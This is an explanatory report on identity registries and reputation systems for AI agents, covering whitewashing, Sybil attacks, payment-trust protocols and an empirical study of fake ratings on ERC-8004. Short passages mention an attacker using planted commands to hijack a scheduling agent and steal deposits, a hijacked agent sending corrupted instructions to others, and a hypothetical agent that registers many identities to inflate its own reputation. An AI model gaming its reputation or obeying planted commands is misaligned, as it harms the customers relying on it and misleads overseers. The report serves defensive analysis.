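The American proposal concerns the government's own systems. Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, called in August for a common identity system across government agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). PYMNTS compares this to a digital "birth certificate" for agents. Cossa was concerned that security rules used to give every user as little access as possible, whereas an agent now gets all the access it needs to work independently.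 His office planned to start testing tools in the autumn. The proposal would not require Fernhill or Pratt to register.

### Who controls entry

| Registry | Who could be refused | Who can remove an entry | Self-hosted agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Name Service (draft) | Anyone without a domain | The operator or the registration authority; the log keeps the history | Possible with a domain and a reachable address, or through a platform |
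| MCP Registry (in use) | Anyone without a GitHub account | The registry's keepers, though copies may survive | Possible for tools, with a GitHub account |
| Cloudflare's verified bots (in use) | Operators that fail its checks on identity or conduct | Cloudflare | Possible in principle, but the key may identify the person |
| Estonia's agent code (bill) | Companies at first, and people without a personal code | Presumably the state | Possible, since the code belongs to the person |

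The table leaves out China's standard because the reports on it don't describe rules for entry, and the American plan because it isn't for outsiders.

### The case against gatekeepers

A registry can shut people out without legal authority if enough websites rely on it. If Cloudflare withdrew Fernhill's verified status, every site that relies on Cloudflare's checks would immediately stop recognising Fernhill, including sites that had never had a complaint about it. Each site could still choose to admit unverified agents, but a clinic that leaves such settings to its web host might never learn that it had turned away a patient's assistant.

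Cloudflare sells bot filtering, so it would also gain if more sites treated unverified agents with suspicion. Its chief technology officer, Dane Knecht, endorsed ANS in the Linux Foundation's announcement as part of "a shared foundation of trust". Operators would depend less on Cloudflare if it accepted an ANS entry in place of its own registration, but Knecht didn't promise this in his statement.

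A government could go much further and require by law that every agent carry an ID from a state office and that websites refuse agents without one. The office could then revoke a single entry and stop a journalist's AI assistant from buying train tickets, renewing a prescription or reading foreign news. It wouldn't have to charge the journalist with anything, and it could blame a technical fault. Such a revocation would do more harm as people came to depend on agents for more everyday tasks.

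If the office also had to certify agents as safe, it could learn about their users' illnesses, travel plans and relationships before it revoked anything. A country with independent courts could limit what the office looked at and whom it removed. Elsewhere, a government could easily use a compulsory registry to monitor and punish people.

This is a warning about what such a system would make possible. The Estonian bill would make registration voluntary, and the reports on China's standard don't show that anyone has used it against critics. Still, a single framework for all agents would be easier to abuse than a scheme that people can ignore.

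One way to reduce the danger is to require registration only of agents that work for companies and public bodies. A bank's agent can affect thousands of people, and the bank is already on a public register. Personal agents could keep a pseudonym that a platform would link to a name only under a court order. Estonia's bill starts with individuals instead. A scammer could call his agent personal to avoid registering, so a clinic would still need its own precautions.

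### Competition, open rules and appeals

If registries competed, an operator shut out of one could turn to another. *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) proposes that operators describe their agents and tools once, on their own domains, and that any number of search services index the descriptions. An operator dropped from one index would keep its description and could still appear in the others. ANS would similarly allow several registration authorities and several competing scoring companies.

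But Fernhill gains nothing from a second registry unless the clinic accepts it. Competition also lets a fraudster pick the registry with the weakest checks, so websites will want a list of acceptable registries. Whoever writes that list becomes a gatekeeper too. Certificates for secure websites developed in a similar way, with many authorities competing to issue them but browser makers deciding which authorities to trust.

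Open criteria make arbitrary refusals easier to spot. A rule such as "the applicant must control the domain" lets Fernhill predict the outcome and prove that a refusal was a mistake. Rules about conduct are harder to make this clear. A limit of ten requests a second is easy to check, but a ban on "abusive behaviour" leaves the keeper to decide what counts as abuse. A registry that enforces rules as vague as that ban should at least publish its decisions with reasons.

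Appeals are the least developed of these safeguards. ANS's reversible suppression is a good start, because a mistaken finding need not end in permanent removal, but the draft has no procedure for an operator to dispute the authority's decision. Under a fair procedure, Fernhill would learn what it was accused of and could have someone outside the registry review the case. Its entry could stay visible with a warning during the appeal, unless its keys had been stolen, because a thief could do a lot of damage in that time.

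The clinic can best protect Pratt's nephew by serving unregistered agents at lower limits, as Chan and colleagues suggested for agents without IDs. It might let such an agent read opening hours freely and hold one flu-jab slot at a time, but require a phone call to confirm anything more serious. Fraudsters would get the same service, so the limits have to ensure that they can do no worse than leave a few slots empty. If the clinic sets the limits so low that an unregistered agent can't book anything, registration will in practice be compulsory for its patients, even if the law doesn't require it.

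## Can reputation keep an agent honest if it can start again under a new name?

Low limits stop an unknown agent from doing much harm, but the clinic would like to relax them for agents that have behaved well elsewhere. Suppose a scheduling agent collects deposits from patients, passes them on to clinics and keeps a small fee. After it has been honest for a year, clinics send it more patients. If it kept one week's deposits, its operator would gain that money at once but lose most of the agent's future business. As long as the lost business is worth more than the deposits, the operator has a reason to keep the agent honest, even if nobody could sue.

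Reputation can keep an agent honest only if a bad record stays with the agent's operator. An operator can abandon the agent's name after a theft and return under a new one, a practice called whitewashing. It can also run many false identities and have them praise one another, a form of Sybil attack.

### Why newcomers have to pay their dues

Whitewashing is older than AI agents. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) mentions a woman who gained sympathy in an online support group by inventing an eating disorder. When the members found out, she moved to other groups with new stories.

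In their model, players meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, each gets 0. Everyone can see the full history of every name, and in each period some players leave and the same number of new ones arrive.

When names are permanent, players can keep each other honest by cheating only those who broke the rules in the last period. But if players can change names freely, one can cheat, collect the payoff of 2, and return as a newcomer whom everyone treats well. The players could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single offence. That would deter a rational cheat, but one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everybody.

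A sturdier solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Established players cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers put up with it until they have a record. A player who changes names has to go through this again. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium does substantially better. If a share α of the players leaves each period, the average payoff is about 1 − α/(2 − α). When a tenth of them leave, the average is about 0.95, compared with 1 under permanent names. The total loss is small, but most of it falls on newcomers who have done nothing wrong.

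In practice, the dues for newcomers are usually milder. On the auction site eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. People who traded cards for the game Magic expected the newcomer to send a card first. The clinic could likewise ask agents without a record to pay the deposit in advance.

### Why the clinic can't count its visitors

Friedman and Resnick assume that the public history is accurate, but a Sybil attack can fill it with false praise. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed how hard it is to rule out false identities without a central authority. Lacking one, the clinic could only test visitors itself or rely on what other visitors say about them.

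To test its visitors, the clinic could set each one a puzzle that takes a computer a minute to solve. But an attacker with ρ times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can answer for ρ identities. A data centre 10,000 times as powerful as the laptop of Pratt's nephew could therefore pass as 10,000 laptops. The clinic would also have to test everyone at the same time, or the attacker could use one machine to pass repeatedly under different names.

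Relying on other visitors is no safer. Suppose the clinic accepts any agent that five accepted agents vouch for. An attacker who gets five identities accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as he likes. Douceur concludes that such schemes work only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone at once, and more agents must vouch for a newcomer than there are dishonest participants. He considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system.

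Agents make the problem worse because an operator can copy one almost for free. Xia and colleagues point out that proofs of personhood, which rely on a person's body or social ties, don't work for software. Fake ratings are already a practical problem on ERC-8004, a public system for registering and rating agents, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026).

A central authority can solve the problem only if it gives each party exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method for ensuring this. In practice, somebody has to check applicants by hand or in person, which is expensive. Somebody also has to find and cancel stolen identities.

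### How a good name can make theft more tempting

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an operator's choice between preserving an agent's good reputation and exploiting it for gain. The paper describes the agent's record with two numbers between 0 and 1. The reputation level, *F*, measures how good its ratings are, and the maturity, *M*, measures how much evidence supports them. The amount of business customers entrust to the agent, *v*, grows with both. In the paper's calculations, *v* = √(*F* × *M*), so an agent with perfect ratings but a maturity of 0.01 gets a tenth of the business it would get at full maturity.

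In each period, the operator can stay honest and earn a fee *f* on each unit of business. Or it can steal a share *θ* of the business it is handling, pay a reset cost *r*, and start again with almost no record. Customers may also require a stake, which is money the agent deposits and loses if it cheats. The stake is *s* for each unit of business. Cheating pays if

(*θ* − *s*)*v* − *r* + *βV*(new record) > *fv* − costs + *βV*(old record)

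Here *V* is the value of all profits the operator can expect from a given record. The discount factor *β* is the present value of 1 earned one period from now. The costs are providing good service and leaving the stake locked up.

#### An illustration

The following numbers are invented and leave out most of the model's detail. The scheduling agent makes a profit of 10 a period with a good name and 2 while rebuilding one. The discount factor is 0.95, and a reset costs 5. If the agent cheats, it starts rebuilding at once and loses 8 in each of the next *n* periods, counting the current one. The total cost of cheating is

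5 + 8 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹) = 5 + 160 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

| Periods needed to rebuild | Cost of cheating | Would a gain of 50 tempt the operator? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.6 | Yes |
| 6 | 47.4 | Yes |
| 7 | 53.3 | No |
| 12 | 78.5 | No |
| The name never recovers | 165 | No |

If rebuilding takes only two periods, a stake of about 30 is enough to keep the agent honest, because it reduces the gain to 20. As the last row shows, anyone who trusts this agent with more than 165 can't rely on its reputation alone, however long a new one would take to build.

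#### Larger sums for trusted agents

The main concern in the model is that customers tend to entrust larger sums to agents with better records. A better reputation therefore increases both the future profit the operator would lose by cheating and the amount the operator can steal today.

Gatta and colleagues work out which effect is stronger when records change very slowly. Without a stake, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation if *θ* > *f*/(1 − *β*), where the right-hand side is the value of earning the fee on one unit of business in every period for ever. In most of the paper's calculations, the agent can steal 70% of what it handles and earns a fee of 6%. With a discount factor of 0.95, the fees are worth 1.20 for each unit of business, more than the 0.70 the agent could steal, so a better reputation makes the agent safer. With a factor of 0.9, they are worth only 0.60, so each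 additional unit makes theft more attractive. The clinic should therefore not treat a long clean record as sufficient reason to let an agent hold ten times as many deposits.

In the model, operators also generally have less reason to cheat if a theft forces them to start from nothing than if they can keep the old name with a lower rating. A rating system that averages one theft into hundreds of good reviews lets a thief keep much of his reputation.

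An agent can also escape a bad record without changing its name if old ratings lose weight over time. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) built a rating system called Cairn, in which a rating loses half its weight every three days and most of it within two weeks. In their simulations, some agents behaved well at first and then gave only wrong answers. The system detected 95% of these agents within the simulated period and sent them little work. As the bad ratings faded, the agents got work again, until new bad ratings exposed them. Ratings fade so that an agent that has fixed a fault can recover.

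Gatta and colleagues haven't tested their model on data from real markets. They also assume that misconduct always damages the offender's record, so a thief who goes unnoticed would have even less to fear.

### What the remedies cost an honest newcomer

In the illustration, each of these measures would stop an operator that can rebuild its name in two periods from stealing 50. Each row assumes the other figures stay the same.

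| Remedy | What it would take | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Tying the agent to a legal person | The bad record follows the operator for at least 7 periods | Proving who it is |
| Entry fee | 30, never returned | 30 |
| Stake | 30, returned when the agent leaves | 1.5 a period while the money is locked up |
| Probation | 7 periods instead of 2 | About 33 in lost profit |
| Limit on exposure | The agent never holds more than 20 | Larger jobs go elsewhere |

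#### A legal person behind the agent

If others know who runs an agent, they can hold its record against the operator's next agent. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) proposes a registry that carries an operator's violations over to any agent it registers later, although it is still unclear how the registry's safeguards would perform under attack. Knowing who runs each agent also helps against false praise. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a reputation system can disregard endorsements when many of them lead back to one principal. Legal entity identifiers could link agents to the companies that run them.

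A dishonest operator can still hide behind somebody else. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on China's plans for agent identity, describes "straw" principals, people whom an operator pays, coerces or tricks into passing the identity check. The system checks each person only once, so one straw can register any number of agents. The paper notes that every compulsory real-name system has produced a market in verified accounts, and predicts that this one will too.

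Honest newcomers lose their anonymity, and people without the right documents can't take part. Friedman and Resnick propose a gentler version, similar to later personhood credentials, in which an intermediary blindly signs one pseudonym per person for each marketplace. In their model, these pseudonyms allow nearly full cooperation without mistreating newcomers, but Pratt's nephew would still have to prove his identity to the intermediary.

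#### Fees and stakes

An entry fee deters whitewashing because each new name costs money. It also works without anyone having to judge whether an agent has behaved badly. But the same fee is harder on some people than on others. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, money matters a hundred times as much to poor players as to wealthy ones, so a fee high enough to stop the wealthy from cheating keeps the poor out. A large operator would hardly notice a £30 fee for each agent, but that fee might put off Pratt's nephew.

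An honest agent gets its stake back, so a stake costs it less than a fee of the same size. In the illustration, an agent that leaves after ten periods loses about 12 by having its money locked up, compared with 30 for the fee. But locking up the money still costs 1.5 a period, which is three-quarters of what a newcomer earns at first. Somebody also has to decide when an agent has cheated and should lose its stake. Friedman and Resnick saw this as a disadvantage on the internet, where people often distrust central authorities.

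Gatta and colleagues find a less obvious drawback of higher stakes. Honest agents put less effort into their service, because the locked-up money makes extra business less profitable. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. Paying interest on the stake would also help. If an agent could earn a lot elsewhere with the money, a larger stake can even increase the temptation to cheat at some levels of business. But under the paper's main assumptions, it never makes cheating worthwhile where honesty was more profitable before. They leave open whether very large stakes could do so.

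#### Probation

Probation makes a new name less valuable, so it works like the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model. It requires no documents or deposits, but somebody has to give newcomers enough work to show how they behave.

Chard and colleagues simulated a system for identifying agents that always gave wrong answers, and scored it on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The system scored 1.00 when agents chose partners at random, and 0.94 when they favoured partners with better ratings but still used others. The score fell to 0.07 when agents refused to deal with anyone below a fixed rating and level of evidence. The refused agents got no work, so nobody collected the evidence needed to identify the bad ones. A strict cut-off would also shut out honest newcomers. The clinic's low-risk flu-jab slots would give them a chance to build a record.

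### Limits that false identities can't raise

A payment system can limit the total amount that false identities can take together, without working out which identities are false. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes a protocol that does this. It records how much trust each agent extends to each of the others, as a sum of money.

1. The buyer looks for a chain of trust that leads to the seller. For instance, the buyer may trust a clinic with £20, and the clinic may trust the seller with £10.
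2. The protocol allows the payment only if every link has enough unused trust. This chain supports a payment of up to £10, and the buyer can combine several chains for a larger one.
3. The protocol makes the payment and reserves that amount of trust on every link, so that no other payment can use it at the same time.
4. If the buyer is satisfied, the protocol releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link from buyer to seller for the amount paid. If the buyer complains, the reserved trust is gone for good. If the buyer says nothing before the deadline, the protocol releases it and adds nothing.

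Suppose two honest agents each trust a fraudster with £10. He creates thousands of identities and has them trust each other with £1,000 apiece. Any payment from an honest agent to one of these identities must still pass through one of the two £10 links, so honest agents can't have more than £20 at risk at any moment. In general, the amount at risk is at most the total trust that honest agents extend to dishonest ones.

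Zhang and colleagues tested the protocol with up to 10,000 false identities, on a network based on real Ethereum transactions and on artificial networks. The amount at risk stayed the same under the protocol but grew 10,000-fold under two simpler rules, one that counted positive ratings and one that added up the reported value of transactions. These results follow from the rules, so the test mainly confirms that the software applies them correctly.

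The protection also causes some honest agents' payments to be refused. On the Ethereum network, which had only 1,055 agents and 1,628 links, 44 of 100 sample payments were larger than the available trust could support, and the protocol admitted only 50 even with the most generous limits on its search for chains. With the same limits, it admitted every payment on an artificial network of 8,192 well-connected agents. The protocol would therefore be least useful in a young market, where most agents are newcomers. A new seller can buy its first trust from designated starting accounts, but it must pay a non-refundable £10 fee for £10 of trust. The protocol also assumes that these starting accounts are honest, so Douceur's conclusion that trust has to start somewhere still applies.

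The limit applies to the amount at risk at one moment, not to total losses over time. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the protocol restores the trust and the fraudster can use it again. A malicious buyer can also make false complaints to destroy trust between honest agents. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with chains of up to ten links, the buyer can destroy trust worth at most nine times what he has paid honest agents.

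*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to protect rankings. It rates sellers by the payments of buyers who share a supplier with the person asking, so a fake buyer has to spend real money at suppliers that its target already uses. Based on records of 66 million payments by agents, the paper calculates that putting a fake seller at the top of the rankings seen by 813 buyers would cost $8,259 under its best rating method, or 20% of what those buyers had spent. Simply counting the buyers who share a supplier would reduce the cost to $358. Under the best method, reaching only the biggest spender would cost $291, although that buyer had spent $12,612.

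Ramji and colleagues judged a ranking by whether it predicted which seller a buyer would pay next, not whether the seller did good work. New sellers get no rating until a related buyer pays them.

### When the operator isn't the one who decides

Reputation deters cheating only if whoever controls the agent wants its future profits. An operator that plans to close next month has little future business to protect, and somebody who hijacks the agent has none. If an attacker uses planted commands to steal the scheduling agent's deposits, the attacker keeps the money and the operator loses its reputation and its stake. A better reputation then makes the agent a more attractive target without deterring the attacker. A stake still gives the operator a reason to invest in security, and it could compensate patients if the rules require it to be paid to them.

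Penalties can also punish the wrong agent. In *SYLVA* (2026), a design for agent marketplaces, agents that fail checks lose part of their stake, and the system deactivates them once too little is left. The paper describes an attack in which a hijacked planning agent sends corrupted instructions to honest agents so that they fail the checks and lose stake.

An agent may also misbehave without anyone intending it to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a hypothetical agent that finds its own way to improve its reputation, by registering many identities. Ordinary faults, such as confusing American and British dates, aren't decisions that a penalty could change. A penalty might persuade the operator to test more carefully, but it won't prevent faults the operator couldn't have foreseen.

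Past conduct can still help the clinic predict such faults. If version 4.2 of an assistant has double-booked patients at other clinics, for whatever reason, the receptionist can ring patients to confirm its bookings. However, *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) observes that existing reputation methods assume fairly stable identities and don't directly address replaced code or agents that behave differently from one subject to another. A limit on exposure works regardless of the agent's record or anyone's motives. If the scheduling agent may hold only one day's deposits, the clinic's patients can lose no more than that at once, whether a thief has taken over the agent or it has misread a date.

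## Do ratings of agents work where they have been tried?

A clinic that limits how many deposits an unknown agent may hold might raise the limit if other clinics had rated the agent well. The main public test of such ratings is ERC-8004, an open system in which anyone can register an agent and almost anyone can rate it. It went live in January 2026 and had collected about 155,000 ratings by mid-May. Most came from reviewers whose accounts appear to be linked, and almost none included evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent.

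De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed the system in *ERC-8004*, a draft standard from August 2025. They wanted agents from different organisations to find and judge each other with no earlier relationship and no central company that could refuse or remove them. Pratt's nephew could register the agent on his laptop on the same terms as Fernhill.

### From registration to a first rating

ERC-8004 runs on blockchains, which are distributed ledgers that no single company can alter. People use them through accounts, each of which is a key pair like the one Fernhill uses to sign requests. Anyone can open any number of accounts without giving a name, but they must pay a small fee in the blockchain's own currency to add an entry to the ledger. A blockchain can also store programs, called smart contracts, which run the same way for everybody.

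ERC-8004 consists of three such programs:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file that describes the agent.
- The reputation registry stores ratings.
- The validation registry is meant to store the results of independent checks. A checker might run the agent's job again, for example, or examine an attestation from secure hardware.

The scheduling agent that collects deposits for clinics could get its first rating as follows.

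1. Its operator opens an account on a blockchain called Base and puts a dollar's worth of currency in it.
2. The operator sends the identity registry the web address of the agent's file. The registry issues the next free number, say 51204, and records the operator's account as the owner.
3. The file gives the agent's name, a description such as "books physiotherapy appointments", and an address where other agents can reach it.
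4. Pratt's assistant finds the entry, contacts the agent, books a slot and pays. The blockchain records none of this, except perhaps the payment.
5. The assistant sends a rating to the reputation registry from an account of its own.
6. The registry checks that this account is neither the agent's owner nor an operator whom the owner has authorised. It then stores the rating, which anyone can read.

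The rating might look like this:

```
agent:      51204
reviewer:   0x7be1...
value:      87
decimals:   0
label:      starred
evidence:   (optional link, for example to a proof of payment)
```

The label identifies what the first number measures, and the second number sets the position of its decimal point. In examples from ChaosChain Labs, which published a version of the software, the value 9977 with two decimals means a service was available 99.77% of the time. The assistant can withdraw its rating later, which marks the entry but doesn't delete it. Anyone can attach a reply, so the operator could show that it had refunded an unhappy customer.

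The agent's number is a token that its owner can sell, and the ratings go with it, so a fraudster could buy a good reputation. Even an honest buyer might not get the performance the ratings describe. A participant in the public discussion of the standard, *ERC-8004*, objected that the same agent will usually produce different results when somebody else runs the same task on another computer.

Some real ratings contain very little information. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), a page from a blockchain company's search tool, shows that agent 9382 on Ethereum received a score of 100 on 6 February 2026 with the comment "Audited implementations of ERC-8004 lead to higher confidence in deployments." Quicknode also shows that agent 1380 on Base had received the same score and comment the day before, and that agent 9382 received another 100 from a different account less than four minutes after its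 first, with a comment praising ERC-8004's governance features. None of the comments mentions anything that either agent had done.

### Thousands of agents, few services

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, by Xihan Xiong and five co-authors, examines every registration and rating on Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from their launch to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
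|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once these are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
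| Median cost of giving a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Few of the 173,473 registrations lead to an agent that anyone could hire. On Ethereum, 53% have no link to a file. On BNB Smart Chain, most files are valid but seldom list a service, and more than half of all registrations there share one description of a trading agent. Even the 3%, 4% and 15% may be too high, because they are based on the services that files declare, whether or not anything responds at the address.

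An operator may have an honest reason for an empty entry, such as reserving a number before its agent is ready. Platforms also register agents in bulk for their users. An account linked to one platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 numbers on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different accounts. The ratings on so many empty entries are harder to explain. On Base, reviewers rated 11,800 agents that had no file, and therefore no description or address where a customer could reach them.

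Registrations have continued to grow. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated) counted 530,266 on 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026, but found that business remained limited. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that 95% of agents on Ethereum had no client on record by 9 June, and that agents rarely rated each other. Other members of the research forum where this analysis appeared replied that much of what agents do is never recorded on a blockchain. OB-David agreed, and thought that Ethereum's high fees made the record even less complete. An agent without ratings may therefore still have customers.

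### How the study identified false reviewers

A new account can't pay the fee for a rating until somebody sends it currency. Xiong and colleagues traced these first payments and grouped reviewers whose first currency came from the same account, either directly or through a chain of payments. They also linked reviewers on different blockchains who had the same first funder. They flagged the reviewers in these groups as Sybils, or false identities.

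A shared funder is a good clue but not proof. Two strangers who buy their first currency from the same exchange may both receive it from the exchange's account, and a platform may open and fund accounts for all its customers. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders, but they don't describe excluding exchanges, and they give no error rate. The BNB Smart Chain figure of 59.2% also comes from a very small sample, 45 of 76 reviewers.

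The behaviour of particular groups is more convincing evidence. On BNB Smart Chain, one account funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all the ratings there, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those accounts were never active again. Exchange customers would be unlikely to behave so uniformly. The study's main test could have missed the 80 accounts because the operator funded them through a smart contract. The researchers found them by tracing who had used the contract. The test can therefore miss false reviewers as well as flag honest ones.

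The data on payments suggest that some flagged reviewers were real customers. On Base, 770 ratings cited a payment, and flagged reviewers wrote 713 of these. The study matched 668 of the cited payments to real transfers into one platform's escrow account, which holds a buyer's money until the seller has done the work. Flagged reviewers must therefore have written at least 611 of the ratings that cited real payments. These reviewers may have been ordinary customers whose accounts got money from the same source. Or an operator may have paid itself, or copied the details of somebody else's payment, to make its ratings look genuine.

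If all the flags are right, most rated agents on the two cheaper blockchains were rated only by linked accounts. On Base, removing the flagged ratings leaves 24,822 of the 28,592 rated agents with no ratings. Among agents that still have ratings, the median score falls by 11 points on Ethereum, rises by 9 on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changes on Base. So the linked accounts did not always raise agents' scores, and some may belong to automatic scoring services. The pattern on Ethereum looks more like deliberate promotion. Flagged reviewers there had rated 81% of the rated agents with a valid file and a declared service, the ones a customer would be most likely to choose.

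### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that a score must meet before a stranger can rely on it. The ratings behind it must measure the same thing, a few dishonest reviewers must not be able to move it at will, each rating must reflect a real dealing, and manipulating the score must be unprofitable. They found that the simplest score, the average of all an agent's ratings, met none of these conditions.

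#### Comparable values

The registry accepts almost any number under any label. Suppose the scheduling agent has a customer rating of 90, is available 99.77% of the time and takes 560 milliseconds to respond. The average of these is about 250, and it would go up if the agent became slower. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of them were amounts of revenue.

Readers can filter ratings by label, but reviewers use the same label in different ways. Among 19 ratings labelled "review" on Ethereum, the median was 4, yet a quarter were 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100. Ratings with some other labels can't distinguish between agents because they are all the same. All 2,946 ratings labelled "trade" on Base were 0, and all 957 labelled "miner-vouch" were 1.

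Conventions for entering scores could help. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* suggests that catalogues of agents convert stars to a 100-point scale, so that one star becomes 20 and two stars become 40. The registry doesn't enforce this, so a reviewer can enter 2 for two stars, which will look like almost the lowest possible score.

If scores measured quality, an agent that scores well on one blockchain should usually score well on another. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents that had ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. This low correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, leaving little difference to compare.

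#### Robustness

The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, with an average of 99.9. A single further rating could reduce that average to zero. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one more rating of value *v* gives a new average of

(*n* × *m* + *v*) / (*n* + 1)

Here *n* × *m* is 1,552 × 99.9, or 155,044.8, so a rating of −155,044.8 cancels the sum. The registry would accept it, since its limit is a number with 38 zeros. A large positive rating can likewise take an unknown agent to the top of the scale. This is a calculation of what the registry allows, and the researchers didn't submit any ratings to test it.

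An earlier draft on Ethereum's website would have prevented this. It limited scores to between 0 and 100, and it accepted a rating only if the agent's owner or operator had signed a permission for that reviewer. The system that went live has neither rule. A participant in the discussion of *ERC-8004* had argued for dropping the permission requirement, saying that it didn't stop false identities and that it inhibited honest feedback. The participant was right about false praise, because a dishonest operator would sign permissions for its own accounts. But the requirement would have made it harder for strangers to post false complaints.

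Limiting the scale to 100 would still leave averages easy to move. To raise an average from *m* to a target *t*, an attacker who always gives 100 needs at least

*n* × (*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*)

ratings. An agent with four ratings that average 85 needs 4 × 5 / 10 = 2 of them to reach 90. On each blockchain, the median agent in the study needed only one, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

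A median, the middle value when the ratings are put in order, would be harder to manipulate than an average. One extreme rating barely affects the median of an agent that has hundreds. An attacker would need about as many ratings as the honest reviewers have given to control it. But a median offers little protection to most agents, because rated agents on Ethereum had an average of two ratings each.

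#### Real dealings

A reviewer doesn't have to show that it used the agent. It can link its rating to a file that names a payment or a task, but the registry doesn't check the file. On each of the three blockchains, at least 98.7% of ratings cited neither a payment nor a task.

Some reviewers might have been customers who didn't say so. Xiong and colleagues therefore looked for payments by reviewers through x402, a system that lets programs pay for individual web requests, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar. Only 6.2% of the reviewers on Base had made an x402 payment to anyone during the study, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings.

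The researchers call this a conservative test because it counts a reviewer as a paying customer if it paid any agent, even one it never rated. That is true for x402 payments in this currency, but the test would miss a customer who used a free service or paid by card. The result therefore doesn't prove that the other reviewers invented their dealings, though it does mean the clinic can't tell whether any particular one did.

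#### The price of a good name

The fee for a rating is small, and the registry requires no stake. At the median price on Base, a thousand ratings cost $2.70. The median agent can reach an average of 90 with one more top rating, so a typical manipulation costs about a quarter of a cent on Base and 5.5 cents on Ethereum.

Xiong and colleagues compared this cost with the money that agents on Base had received through x402. Among agents with payments they could trace, the median was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating, and the mean was $16.74. The study didn't measure how much an attacker could gain by changing an agent's score, and the agent's past earnings are only a rough guide to that. But an attack this cheap pays for itself if it brings in even one small job. The sums also suggest that the system has hardly faced serious attackers yet, because there has been so little to steal.

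### The designers' reply

The ERC-8004 draft on Ethereum's website warned that false identities could still inflate an agent's reputation, and the designers didn't present the average of all ratings as trustworthy. They thought the system was useful because it makes ratings public and puts them in one format. They expected other people to build services on top of it, such as ones that work out which reviewers deserve trust.

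The live system partly reflects this view. Its built-in averaging function works only if the reader names the reviewers to include. If the clinic named five other clinics, the average would leave out ratings from a fraudster's 10,000 accounts. It would also leave out a rating of −155,044.8 unless one of the five had sent it.

Xiong and colleagues say that the services meant to vet reviewers don't exist yet. Choosing a label doesn't make ratings comparable, and an outside service would still have to work with ratings that are easy to fake and rarely cite evidence. One company, Helixa, ignores the registry's average and calculates its own score for agents on Base, but this helps only people who use Helixa.

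Choosing reviewers by hand works best for a clinic that already knows, say, five reliable clinics, but that clinic could ring them instead. Their reviews might also cover few agents. Reviewers on Ethereum had rated an average of 2.5 agents each, so five of them would cover about a dozen agents out of 32,343. A longer list would help, but whoever compiled it would become a gatekeeper, which the designers wanted to avoid.

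A reader who chooses which reviewers to rely on must also be able to recognise them, which reduces the reviewers' privacy. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* (2026) points out that ERC-8004 creates a permanent public record of which clients have dealt with which agents. If Pratt's assistant rates a physiotherapy agent and then a debt adviser's agent from the same account, anyone who learns whose account it is can read both ratings. ACTA proposes to hide such links with anonymous credentials.

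### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to the standard. Each would help, but each leaves a difficulty.

| Recommended change | What it would improve | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Define one test for whether an agent is active, and hide those that fail | Empty entries no longer look like agents | An operator can set up an address that answers but does nothing |
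| Give each label a fixed unit and range, and create one official label for overall quality | Ratings become comparable | Somebody has to define the labels |
| Use a median or similar measure, and limit how much one reviewer can contribute | One extreme rating can't decide a score | One person with many accounts still counts as many reviewers |
| Require evidence of a payment or task, or at least mark ratings that have it | Strangers can't rate agents they never used | An operator can hire its own agent |
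| Make influence expensive, through a stake or by giving more weight to larger customers | Manipulation costs more when more is at stake | Small customers count for less, and somebody has to settle disputes over stakes |
| Group reviewers by common funder or confirmed identity, and limit each group's influence | Opening more accounts no longer helps | Honest customers of one platform may count as one reviewer |

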